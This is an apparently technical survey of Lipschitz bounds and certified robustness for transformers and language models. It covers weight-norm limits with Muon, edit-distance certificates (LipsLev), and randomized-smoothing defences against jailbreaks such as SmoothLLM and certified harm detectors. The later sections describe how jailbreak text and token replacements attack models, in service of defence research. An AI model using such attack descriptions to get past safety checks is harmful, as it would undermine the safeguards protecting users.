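*LipsFormer* (2023) changes several parts of a vision transformer. It computes attention scores from the cosine of the angle between query and key, so tokens with large norms cannot produce extreme scores. It replaces LayerNorm with a step that centres the entries without dividing by their standard deviation, and it gives the residual branches adjustable weights. If each f is 1-Lipschitz, 24 stacked connections of the form x + f(x)/24 have a combined Lipschitz bound of about 2.7, compared with about 17 million without the 1/24 weight.

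One version of LipsFormer reached 82.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet without warmup, the usual initial period of very small training steps. This is far above LipNeXt's 57.0%, but the results are not directly comparable because LipsFormer aims at stable training and sets the spectral norms of its matrices only at initialization. Its Lipschitz constant is finite, but nothing keeps it small enough for useful certificates.

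In 2024, Large and colleagues proposed dividing the attention scores by k instead of √k. Suppose the root mean square of the entries in every query, key and value is at most 1. The dot product of a query and a key can then be as large as k, so dividing by k keeps every score between −1 and 1. If every query, key and value changes by at most r in root mean square, the output changes by at most 3r, because the three kinds of change each contribute at most r.

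This limit does not depend on sequence length because it applies to the largest change in any one token, not the total over all tokens. It can still support a Euclidean certificate, since changing the whole input by a distance r moves each token by at most r. Large and colleagues also replaced x + f(x) with a weighted average of x and f(x), as Trockman and Kolter did for convolutional networks. If no token in x or f(x) exceeds a given size, no token in their average does either, so such a network can do without LayerNorm.

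*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes all the matrices in self-attention orthogonal and bounds the softmax part separately. Orthogonal matrices alone are not enough, because all the matrices in the three-token example are already 1. The paper reports deterministic certificates on several language tasks, with better results than earlier methods for certifying transformers.

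### Converting or removing attention

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts from a trained vision transformer, which avoids training a large constrained model from scratch. It replaces the transformer's dot-product attention with Kim and colleagues' squared-distance version, then adjusts each layer by alternating between two steps. One step moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, which tends to lower the Lipschitz bound. The other changes the weights to keep the layer's outputs close to those of the original. A final round of training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

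Gupta and Verma report higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz methods on networks with convolutional and fully connected layers. They also tested the converted transformers with standard attacks, which cannot prove robustness. They acknowledge that self-attention gives transformers an intrinsically high Lipschitz constant.

Other designers remove attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) presents a Lipschitz version of ShiftViT, a vision transformer that exchanges information between patches by shifting some of their channels. LipNeXt also uses shifts, which preserve distances exactly. Hu and colleagues say they avoided attention partly because its Lipschitz constant is not straightforward to control. But a shift moves information a fixed number of positions, whereas attention can retrieve it from a relevant token anywhere in the sequence. That flexibility probably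 matters more for text than for images, since a word may refer to something many sentences earlier.

In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Work on certifying attention has continued since then, including *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, which appeared in November 2026.

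### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

The weak certificates might mean that a Lipschitz constraint rules out the functions transformers need. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, give a theoretical argument against this. Their attention layer updates a token x using a set of context tokens yⱼ:

new x = x − η · Σⱼ Pⱼ·Ayⱼ, with Pⱼ proportional to exp(x·Ayⱼ).

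The same matrix A determines both the scores and the values, and the layer subtracts the average instead of adding it. This average is the gradient of a convex function of x, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function with step size η.

The derivative with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest ‖Ayⱼ‖², so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x if η is at most 2 divided by that maximum, as with the CPL layer for image networks. With context tokens 0, 10 and −10 and A = 1, the variance at x = 0 is 66.7 and η can be at most 0.02. At η = 0.02, the slope is 1 − 0.02 · 66.7 = −0.33, compared with 67 for ordinary attention.

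This result applies only when the context is fixed. In self-attention, every token is also context for the others, and perturbing an image can change all of them at once. Furuya and colleagues prove that their network also has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the context, but it depends on the number of layers and the range of the tokens, and may be large.

Their main theorem concerns functions with a single output that are 1-Lipschitz in x and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any C. They measure changes in the context by the Wasserstein distance between the old and new sets of tokens. On any closed and bounded region, transformers built from their attention layer and CPL-type layers can approximate every such function to any accuracy, regardless of the number of tokens.

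The theorem proves that suitable networks exist, but the architecture does not guarantee that a trained network will be one of them. The matrices before and after the transformer layers have no norm limit, so the proof considers only networks that satisfy the overall Lipschitz constraint. The permitted step size η also depends on how large the tokens can become at each layer, which Furuya and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. Like the earlier approximation theorems for image networks, theirs does not cover functions with several outputs, such as a language model, which has one output for each token in its vocabulary.

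## What happens when a language model is trained under a Lipschitz bound?

A language model reads a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained such models while limiting the norm of every weight matrix, which let them calculate a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. One of their largest models, with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10, predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Another matched the ordinary model's accuracy but had a bound of 10^264.

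### Why Muon makes weight limits enforceable

Most 1-Lipschitz image networks compute their weights with a formula that guarantees the norm. Newhouse and colleagues instead updated the weights directly and corrected them after each optimizer step, so they wanted an optimizer whose steps have a known size.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, scales each entry of an update separately, which does little to control the spectral norm of the whole update. In *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026) derive the range of this norm for Signum, a simpler optimizer that keeps only the sign of each entry. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the spectral norm of the update can be anywhere from about 32 to 1,000, depending on the pattern of signs.

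Muon, an optimizer from 2024, controls the spectral norm directly. It keeps a running average of recent gradients and factors it as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. It then replaces all the singular values with 1:

W_new = (1 − λη)·W − η·UVᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. UVᵀ is the polar factor that LOT uses to build its weights, but Muon uses it only as the direction of the step. *Modular Manifolds*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains Muon's step as gradient descent under a spectral-norm limit. Muon picks the change to W that should reduce the loss fastest among all changes with a spectral norm of at most η.

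Each update therefore has a spectral norm of η, and W's norm can grow by at most η per step. Weight decay removes λη times the current norm. The two effects balance at a norm of 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 no matrix that starts below 10 can exceed 10. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* uses a general theory of optimizers to reach the same conclusion, that Muon with weight decay implicitly solves a training problem with a limit on each matrix's spectral norm.

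Newhouse and colleagues compared the optimizers in 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 images and Shakespeare text. Muon consistently reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound. For example, two small image networks were both about 45% accurate, but the one trained with Muon and weight limits had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon network also stayed more accurate under attack, but the researchers did not compute certificates.

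### Capping the large singular values

Weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same fraction, including small ones that are nowhere near the limit. Spectral normalization has the same drawback. Ideally, the correction would lower only the singular values above the limit, but computing them all at each step would be slow. Newhouse and colleagues approximate this with a method they call spectral soft cap, which needs only matrix multiplications:

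A = W − α·WWᵀW, then W_new = A + α·AAᵀA.

The matrix WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W, and its singular values are the cubes of W's. The first operation therefore turns each singular value x into x − αx³, and the second adds α times the cube of the result. Together they reduce x by about 3α²x⁵, which is tiny for small x and much larger near the limit.

If the limit is 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and there is no weight decay, one step can raise a singular value from 1 to 1.01. Setting α = 0.058 brings it back to 1 and lowers a singular value of 0.5 by only 0.0003. Spectral normalization would divide the whole matrix by 1.01, which would lower the 0.5 value by 0.005. Newhouse and colleagues prove that a suitable α always exists and find the smallest one by solving a quartic equation.

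The proof requires that Muon's update never exceed its stated size. Their approximation of UVᵀ can overshoot by 14.5%, so they choose α to allow for a step that much larger, and add another 5% for rounding errors. The spectral normalization they used for the models with bounds of 10 and 10^264 is less strict: it estimates each norm with two rounds of power iteration, and the finished matrices exceeded their limits by around 10%.

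### Bounding the whole transformer

The bound also requires changes to the architecture. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization and divided the activation function by its steepest slope. They also divided attention scores by k and made residual connections average instead of add, both following earlier work by Large and colleagues. The 145-million-parameter model has 24 residual connections, and each block contributes 1/24 of the average.

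They measure the size of a token by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and the size of a sequence by the size of its largest token. The distance between two sequences is the size of their difference. They rescale the matrix norms to match, though for a square matrix the result is still the spectral norm.

The calculation has two steps because the slope of attention depends on the size of its tokens.

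1. **Bound the token sizes.** Every token starts with a size of at most 1. A feed-forward block can multiply that size by at most the product of its two matrix norms. In an attention block, the value and output matrices play this role. The residual connection averages the old limit with the block's limit.
2. **Bound the slopes.** If the queries, keys and values change by Δq, Δk and Δv, the output of attention changes by at most |Δv| + |v|·|k|·|Δq| + |v|·|q|·|Δk|, where the bars stand for size. The first term covers the changed values under the old attention weights, and the other two cover the changed weights.

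When all sizes are at most 1, this reduces to Large and colleagues' limit of three times the largest change, so Newhouse and colleagues divide the output by 3. For larger tokens, the Lipschitz bound grows with the square of their size. If the network has a bound of L before a block and the block has a bound of B, the bound after the residual connection is (23/24)·L + (1/24)·L·B. With every matrix norm at 1, the network's bound never rises above 1, however many blocks it has.

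### Shakespeare and web text

The first language models in the study had about two million parameters and predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on held-out text. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline that was larger and trained for more steps, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be well tuned. Their best loss, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6. To get these results, they had to halve the learning rate at each successive residual layer, counting back from the output, and they do not know why.

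The web-text experiments started from a highly optimized version of NanoGPT, a small replica of GPT-2. The table shows the main results. Accuracy is how often the model ranks the actual next token first.

| Model | Limit on matrix norms | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
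| LipsFormer design | none after initialization | 0.7 billion | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 has a loss of 5.047, which corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 156 tokens. The equivalent figure for the baseline is 27 tokens. The last model matches the baseline, but it needed four times as many training tokens.

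The published bounds also depend on details of the model and the calculation. *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a thesis from two months earlier, gives bounds of 4, 600 and 10^274 for models with the same accuracies (60%, 21% and 39.4%, respectively).

Part of the accuracy loss at a limit of 1 probably comes from attention. At that limit, Large and colleagues' scaling keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the highest attention weight is at most e² (about 7.4) times the lowest. In a text of 1,000 tokens, no token can receive more than about 0.73% of the attention, so a layer can hardly retrieve one particular word. With a limit of 8, the scores of size-1 tokens can reach 64, enough to put nearly all the attention on one token.

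### Where 10^264 comes from

A bound of 10^264 spread evenly over 24 residual connections would give each a factor of 10^11. The actual factors are very uneven, because the limit on token size grows with depth and attention squares that limit.

The two-step calculation can be done by hand if every matrix norm is exactly 16. The limit on token size grows about 47-fold with each pair of attention and feed-forward blocks, reaching 10^20 after 12 pairs. The first attention block multiplies the Lipschitz bound by about 2,700, and the last by about 10^40. The resulting bound for the whole model is 10^274, close to the published 10^264. With matrix norms of 8, the same calculation gives 10^137, compared with a published 10^134 for spectral normalization.

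If the tokens stayed at size 1, the bound for a limit of 16 would be only about 10^53, so most of the exponent comes from the growing limits on token size. Even raising every matrix norm from 1 to 2 lifts the bound to about ten million, not counting the final scaling of the logits.

Real tokens are far smaller than these limits allow. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in the model with a bound of 10^264 was 160, while the limit on token size was 10^20. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound may be loose. This is good evidence, but it covers only one batch of ordinary text, and a certificate must hold for every input. Small activations also do not guarantee a small slope. Even with a proof that no token entering an attention layer exceeds a size of 160, the formula would still give a bound of about 10^106. A useful bound would require a better way of combining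 the layers, which Newhouse and colleagues leave to future work.

### What a bound of 10 certifies

A bound of 10 is still too large to certify a prediction against most changes of a single word, though it is far smaller than 10^264. In this model, every token starts as a vector of size 1, called its embedding. Two tokens with perpendicular embeddings are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so the bound allows replacing one with the other to change the logits by up to 14.1, measured as the RMS change over the whole vocabulary.

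The RMS of the logits is never more than about 9, because tokens reach the last layer with a size of at most 1, and that layer multiplies them by a matrix with a norm of at most about 1.1 and by a fixed scale of 8. The model's output is therefore always within about 9 of the point where all the logits are zero and every token ties. Since the bound allows the logits to move by 14.1, it cannot rule out such a tie. No prediction can be certified against such a replacement, however confident the model is, and the certified radius can never exceed about 0.9.

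For realistic margins the radius is much smaller. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an RMS change of 1 is a Euclidean distance of about 224, and in the worst case all of it goes into the top two logits. The certified radius is then

M / (√2 · 224 · 10).

A margin of 5 means the model assigns its first choice about 150 times the probability of its second. The radius for that margin is 0.0016, or 0.16% of the size of an embedding. Using the actual weights of the last layer, as in the variant by Tsuzuku and colleagues, could increase the radius, but not beyond 0.9.

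Part of the problem is that this distance measures only the largest change to any token, so replacing one token is as large a change as replacing all of them. A certificate that covered one replacement at a distance of 1.41 would also cover every text in which each token had moved by that much, and the model would have to make the same prediction for all of them. Certifying small edits requires a distance that depends on how many tokens change, such as edit distance.

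### Weight limits as a tool for stable training

As of late 2026, it is hard to find a language model with more than 145 million parameters and an enforced Lipschitz bound on the whole network. Researchers have trained larger models with limits on their weights or updates, but mostly to make training faster and more stable.

When Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization from the modified NanoGPT without limiting its weights, training diverged. With the limits, training was stable without layer normalization or two other common safeguards against large attention scores and logits. This was true even of the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10^264, which is far too large to be useful as a certificate. Small activations might also allow lower-precision number formats. The NanoGPT models already used 8-bit numbers for most matrix multiplications, but the Lipschitz bound doesn't account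 for the resulting rounding errors.

Muon had scaled to models with 16 billion parameters by May 2025, according to Newhouse's thesis. With weight decay, it limits the norm of each matrix it trains, so such limits are possible in models with far more than 145 million parameters. Limiting these norms does not remove the other obstacles to a small Lipschitz bound, such as ordinary normalization and residual connections.

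**Clipping the updates.** SPECTRA, a method from Jiang and colleagues, brings some of Muon's control to other optimizers. It lowers any singular value of an update that exceeds a threshold c and leaves the others unchanged. This limits the weights only indirectly. If each clipped update is multiplied by α, the limit on a matrix's spectral norm settles at αc/λ, by the same balance as in Muon. On language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, SPECTRA lowered the validation loss of AdamW and three other optimizers, allowed larger learning rates, and produced models with smaller weight norms.

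**Fixing the size of the weights.** In *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) use their optimizer, MACRO, to return each weight matrix to a chosen norm after every training step. One version fixes the spectral norm and the other the Frobenius norm. Hyperball, a similar method by Wen, Dang and colleagues, holds the Frobenius norms of both the weights and the updates constant.

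An and colleagues tested MACRO on a 330-million-parameter model after removing its standard learnable normalization layers but keeping a few simpler normalization steps. The table gives the validation loss at different learning rates.

| Optimizer | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.912 | 2.849 | 2.823 | 2.813 | diverged |
| MACRO, Frobenius norm | 2.901 | 2.825 | 2.787 | 2.758 | 2.781 |
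| MACRO, spectral norm | 2.820 | 2.768 | 2.747 | 2.739 | 2.819 |

The fixed norms partly substituted for normalization. In models with standard normalization, the exact norm had little effect on perplexity (a measure of prediction error). Raising the spectral norm of each matrix fivefold in a 600-million-parameter model changed perplexity only from 15.312 to 15.288. In a product of 24 matrix norms, the same change would raise the Lipschitz bound by a factor of about 6 × 10^16. Normalization rescales the activations, which removes most of the effect of the larger norms. The weight norms alone are therefore a poor measure of how sensitive such a model's output is to its input.

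Thinking Machines' post gives another reason to constrain the weights. If the inputs to a layer have length 1, changing its weight matrix by a matrix of spectral norm δ moves its output by at most δ. This is a Lipschitz bound with respect to the weights instead of the input, and it helps a developer choose learning rates for different layers. The post introduces manifold Muon, which keeps all the singular values of a weight matrix at 1, as LipNeXt does with a different update. In a very small test on CIFAR-10, training with manifold Muon gave higher accuracy than training with AdamW, but each step took longer.

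**Limits during fine-tuning.** *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models can learn artificially scrambled languages. It uses what it calls a Lipschitz-Optimizer, which clips the singular values of each weight matrix and keeps the weights close to their starting point. In fine-tuning the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this optimizer got as far in 200 steps as the original optimizer did in 500. It also lowered perplexity on the scrambled languages by about 4% to 7%. Despite its name, the method does not give Llama a useful Lipschitz bound, because it leaves the model's design unchanged, including its attention and normalization layers.

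## What would a certified radius mean for text?

A certificate for an image covers every sufficiently small change to its pixel values. But the smallest possible change to text is one character, or one token for a model that reads tokens, and even that can reverse the meaning. For example, changing one letter turns "The bridge is now safe" into "The bridge is not safe".

Two texts can also mean the same thing but share hardly any words. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must disclose that it is not human whenever a user asks, as several proposed laws would require. One user may type "Are you a Robot?" and another "Am I speaking with a person?". A useful guarantee would cover both questions, but whether it can depends on how the distance between texts is defined.

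### Three distances between texts

Language models turn text into vectors, so the simplest way to measure a radius is by the Euclidean distance between these embeddings. But almost no point near a text's embedding is the embedding of another text. For example, the language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 had a certified radius far too small to cover most single-word changes. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that certificates in embedding space typically cover no edits. Insertions are especially hard to cover, because one extra word shifts every later word.

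Casadio and colleagues represented each sentence by a single vector and verified small classifiers on regions around it. They found that smaller regions were easier to verify but contained few or no other sentences.

A second option is to count substitutions, the positions at which two texts differ. *CluCERT* (2025) defines its certified radius for language models as a number of substituted tokens. This count applies only to texts of equal length, so it cannot describe a missing letter or an added word.

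Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The two sentences about the bridge are one edit apart, whether we count characters or words. The two questions to the chatbot are 20 character edits or five word edits apart.

### How LipsLev turns a margin into a number of edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a method called LipsLev to build text classifiers with a Lipschitz bound for edit distance. Brau and colleagues describe LipsLev as a first step toward Lipschitz certificates in language.

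The classifier turns each character into a vector of 150 numbers. A convolution slides along the text and combines ten neighbouring characters at a time (five for one dataset) into 100 values. After ReLU, the network sums the results over all positions, and a final matrix turns the total into class scores.

Edit distance applies to characters, but the layers pass on sequences of vectors. LipsLev therefore uses an extension called ERP distance, which is the smallest total distance between vectors in matching positions when zero vectors can be inserted anywhere in either sequence. For example, the distance between (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2) is 1, which comes from comparing (3, 1, 2) with (3, 0, 2). Deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing it adds its distance from the new vector.

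Each part of the network then gets a constant:

- **Embedding.** One edit moves the sequence by at most M(E), which is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- **Convolution.** The constant is M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where q is the width of the kernel and Kᵢ is the weight matrix for its i-th position. Each character appears in q windows, once at every position.
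- **ReLU and the sum over positions.** Both have a constant of 1.
- **Final matrix.** For two classes, the constant is the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

The product of these constants, G, is meant to bound how much one edit can change the margin between the predicted class and a rival. To get the certified number of edits, we divide the margin for each rival class by G, take the smallest result, and round down. The formula has no factor of √2 because G applies directly to the difference between the two scores.

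LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant throughout training to keep G at or below 1. Suppose such a classifier scores an article 2.6 higher for "sports" than for "business", and G for this pair is 0.9. Then 2.6/0.9 is about 2.9, so the certificate covers two edits. If no other class gives a smaller number, the article should stay in "sports" after any two character edits.

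### A gap in the proof

The bound is correct for replacements but can fail for insertions and deletions. Suppose an alphabet has two characters with embeddings 1/2 and −1/2, so that M(E) = 1. The model has one filter of width ten whose weights alternate between 1 and −1, so that M(K) = 10, and the final weight difference is 1. According to the theorem, one edit can change the margin by at most 10.

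On a long text that alternates between the two characters, the filter gives 5 at every second position and, after ReLU, 0 at the others. Deleting a character from the middle removes the ten windows that contained it, whose outputs summed to 25. It also creates nine windows that span the gap, whose outputs sum to 10, so the margin falls by 15.

The error is in the convolution step, where the proof minimizes over alignments separately for each position in the kernel, although all positions must share one alignment. To cover this filter, the constant would have to be at least 1.5 times as large, which would shrink the radii.

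The published results show no false certificates. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked every single edit by brute force, and the share of texts that survived was always higher than the share LipsLev certified. That check covers only single edits, so the figures for larger distances depend on the flawed proof whenever an edit is an insertion or deletion.

### Accuracy, speed and size

For each dataset, the table shows the version of LipsLev that certified the most texts at one edit. Interval bound propagation (IBP), a rival verifier, tracks a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network.

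| Test set | Clean accuracy | Robust to every single edit (brute force) | IBP, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

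LipsLev takes about 0.01 seconds for an AG-News article, compared with 29 seconds for brute force and 32 for IBP. Brute force and IBP both have to run at least part of the network on every edited version of the text, and an article can have up to 85,686 versions at a distance of one. At a distance of two there would be billions, so neither method was practical.

On 1,000 fake-news articles, LipsLev certified 88.9% at one edit and 4.3% at ten. Longer texts were generally easier to certify. The certified AG-News articles averaged 259 characters, and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character matters less in a longer text. LipsLev's design may also contribute, since a longer text has more positions that can add to the margin.

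The constraint reduces accuracy a lot. On SST-2 validation data, the same architecture reached 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with LipsLev. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. Adding convolutional layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy, probably because of gradient attenuation.

The main experiments used a single convolution with about 150,000 weights. Moving to a language model would require a Lipschitz bound for attention under edit distance and another for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Changing one letter can make the tokenizer split a word differently, so one character edit may become several token edits.

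### Sampling works with existing models

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles because it needs only a model's outputs. For text, it takes a vote over the outputs for randomly edited copies of the input, instead of noisy copies of an image. Some versions, such as the defence in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), work even with closed models.

Random deletion gives certificates for full edit distance. If two texts differ by one inserted word, deleting that word makes them identical, so many of their random copies coincide. Suppose each token disappears with probability ψ, and an attacker replaces r tokens. All r disappear with probability ψ^r. If p is the share of votes for the winning class on the original text, its share on the altered text is at least

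p − 1 + ψ^r.

When all the votes agree, the majority is certain to hold as long as the chance of deleting every replaced token exceeds 1/2. If 90% of tokens are deleted, that chance is 0.53 for six replacements (0.9⁶) and 0.48 for seven (0.9⁷), so even a unanimous vote can certify at most six. At this deletion rate, the classifier must recognise a text from a tenth of its tokens.

Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, since longer texts can lose a larger share of their words. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would be only four or five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of reachable texts by several million.

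Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied an earlier deletion method to their own classifiers. Against a single edit, it certified more SST-2 sentences than LipsLev (22.4% versus 14.6% for one version) but far fewer AG-News articles (4.6% versus 38.8%). The comparison puts the deletion method at a disadvantage, because these classifiers were not trained to classify texts with 90% of their characters missing.

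### SmoothLLM: a guarantee about fragile attacks

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy, checks whether most of the responses comply or refuse, and returns one from the majority.

SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that the text an attacker adds to a request stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models. The attack success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed but did not reach zero. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters fails with probability 1 − ε.

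In the worked case, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them from the attacker, and each copy gets 24 random changes. The probability that at least six of these changes land in the attacker's text is 97.8%, so each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 · 0.978, or about 93%. With ten copies, the chance that at least half of them defeat the attack is above 99.99% under the formula.

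The arithmetic is correct, but ε comes from average success rates over many attacks, while the formula is valid only if ε holds for each attack. If one attack in twenty survived almost every random change, the average could still be 5%, and extra copies would not stop that attack. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. It does not certify any number of edits, because the 6 measures how much random damage the attack can withstand, not how far an attacker may alter a prompt.

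### Worst-case bounds for a harm detector

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about the attack. It certifies a detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. The detector is guaranteed to still flag a harmful request after an attacker replaces up to a certain number of tokens. The guarantee does not cover insertions, deletions, or the answers of the model that the detector protects.

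One version hides each token with probability 0.1. If the attacker replaces d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability 0.1^d, and the altered request then looks the same as the original. Even if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original, it may flag only 10% of the noisy copies of the altered request after one replacement, 1% after two and 0.01% after four.

The detector must therefore raise an alarm even when very few copies are flagged. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, so one flagged copy in about 22,000 is enough. When they raised it to 10%, the average radius on a sample of configurations fell to zero. They chose the low threshold by testing harmless prompts, but warn that this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

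A GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests, using a million noisy copies per request and 99% confidence. The copies had tokens replaced at random instead of hidden. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B, the average radius was 6.41 replacements, but it covered only changes to padding and to tokens after the request's first ten. Neither radius covers added text of arbitrary length.

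More noise can make the radius larger without making the detector better. If the noise replaces every token, all requests look alike, so the detector gives them all the same answer and the radius in the second test becomes infinite.

### Randomized ablation and an unsupported radius

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. Their method keeps the system's instructions intact, hides a random part of the user's tokens, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tune the model to judge requests from incomplete text. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one type of attack.

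The proof does not support this number. Let ρ be the probability that all the altered tokens are hidden. The proof shows that the winning side's lead in the vote must exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem gives the threshold as 1 − 2ρ. If 70% of the tokens are visible, a single altered token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to overturn any majority. The correct threshold is then 1.4, and a lead can never exceed 1, so the method certifies no edits at this setting.

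Certifying even one edit requires hiding more than half of the tokens. With only 10% visible, the limit is again about six edits, but the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test falls to 34.2%, from 67.9% with 70% visible. The method may still be a good practical defence, since it cut one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests, but that result is not a certified guarantee.

### Why more edits would not cover rephrasing

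LipsLev could not certify most AG-News articles against even one character edit, and the GPT-4o detector's average radius is two tokens. Some rewordings change little more than two tokens. "Are you a Robot?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" are two word edits apart, but seven character edits. "Am I speaking with a person?" is five word edits from either.

A larger radius would not solve the problem. Five word edits can replace all four words of "Are you a Robot?" and add another, so a certificate with that radius would have to cover every text of up to five words. The chatbot would have to treat all of them, including "What time is it?", as questions about whether it is human.

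A correct classifier's radius therefore has an upper limit that a better proof cannot raise. For the sentence about the bridge, the limit is zero if the classifier must decide whether the bridge is safe. Chen and colleagues estimated the limit for their harmful requests by marking the words that carried the harmful meaning. On average, at most 2.12 tokens could change before a request might become harmless. The GPT-4o detector's 2.02 is already close to that limit.

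The limit is higher for longer text if the meaning is spread over more words. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate rose to 14.6 tokens and the best certificate for Llama-3-8B rose to 6.84. But rewording a long request also changes it in more places, so the larger radius may still not cover the reworded version.

Casadio and colleagues tried to cover rewordings directly. They embedded a sentence together with several altered versions of it, enclosed the points in a box, and verified a small classifier on the whole box. These boxes were easier to verify than fixed-shape regions around one sentence and contained more unseen rewordings. But nobody can list the sentences whose embeddings fall inside a box, and the proof does not cover the model that produces the embeddings.

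The box may also contain sentences whose meaning differs from the original's. When asked to rephrase a message that ended by asking whether the chatbot was human, the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?". If that sentence falls inside the verified box, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will wrongly give it the same label as the original message.

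## Could a Lipschitz bound certify that a language model behaves safely?

A certified radius proves only stability, so a proof of safety must also link stability to safe behaviour. Suppose a number g measures how safe a system is, with positive values counting as safe. If g equals a positive value m at a known point and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the system is safe at every point less than m/L away. Certificates for image classifiers have this form, with g as the gap between two class scores.

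The argument has four requirements:

- a property that a formula can express, so that g has a definite value;
- a set of inputs, with a distance that determines which of them are close;
- a proved bound L, small enough to make m/L useful;
- a margin m at the starting point, which someone has to establish separately.

"The model behaves safely" does not meet the first requirement, because nobody has a formula for it. Researchers have instead applied Lipschitz conditions to narrower properties. These conditions may cover changes to the prompt, the training data, a conversation, the model's weights or the answers of human judges.

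### Privacy

Differential privacy is the property with the clearest definition. It limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one example. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

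With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding or removing one person's record makes any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. A common rule of thumb is to keep ε at or below 10.

The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each training example, shortens ("clips") any that are longer than a chosen limit, and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Clipping is necessary because an ordinary network has no useful upper limit on the length of its gradients. Clipping takes extra time and memory, and it can change the direction of the average gradient.

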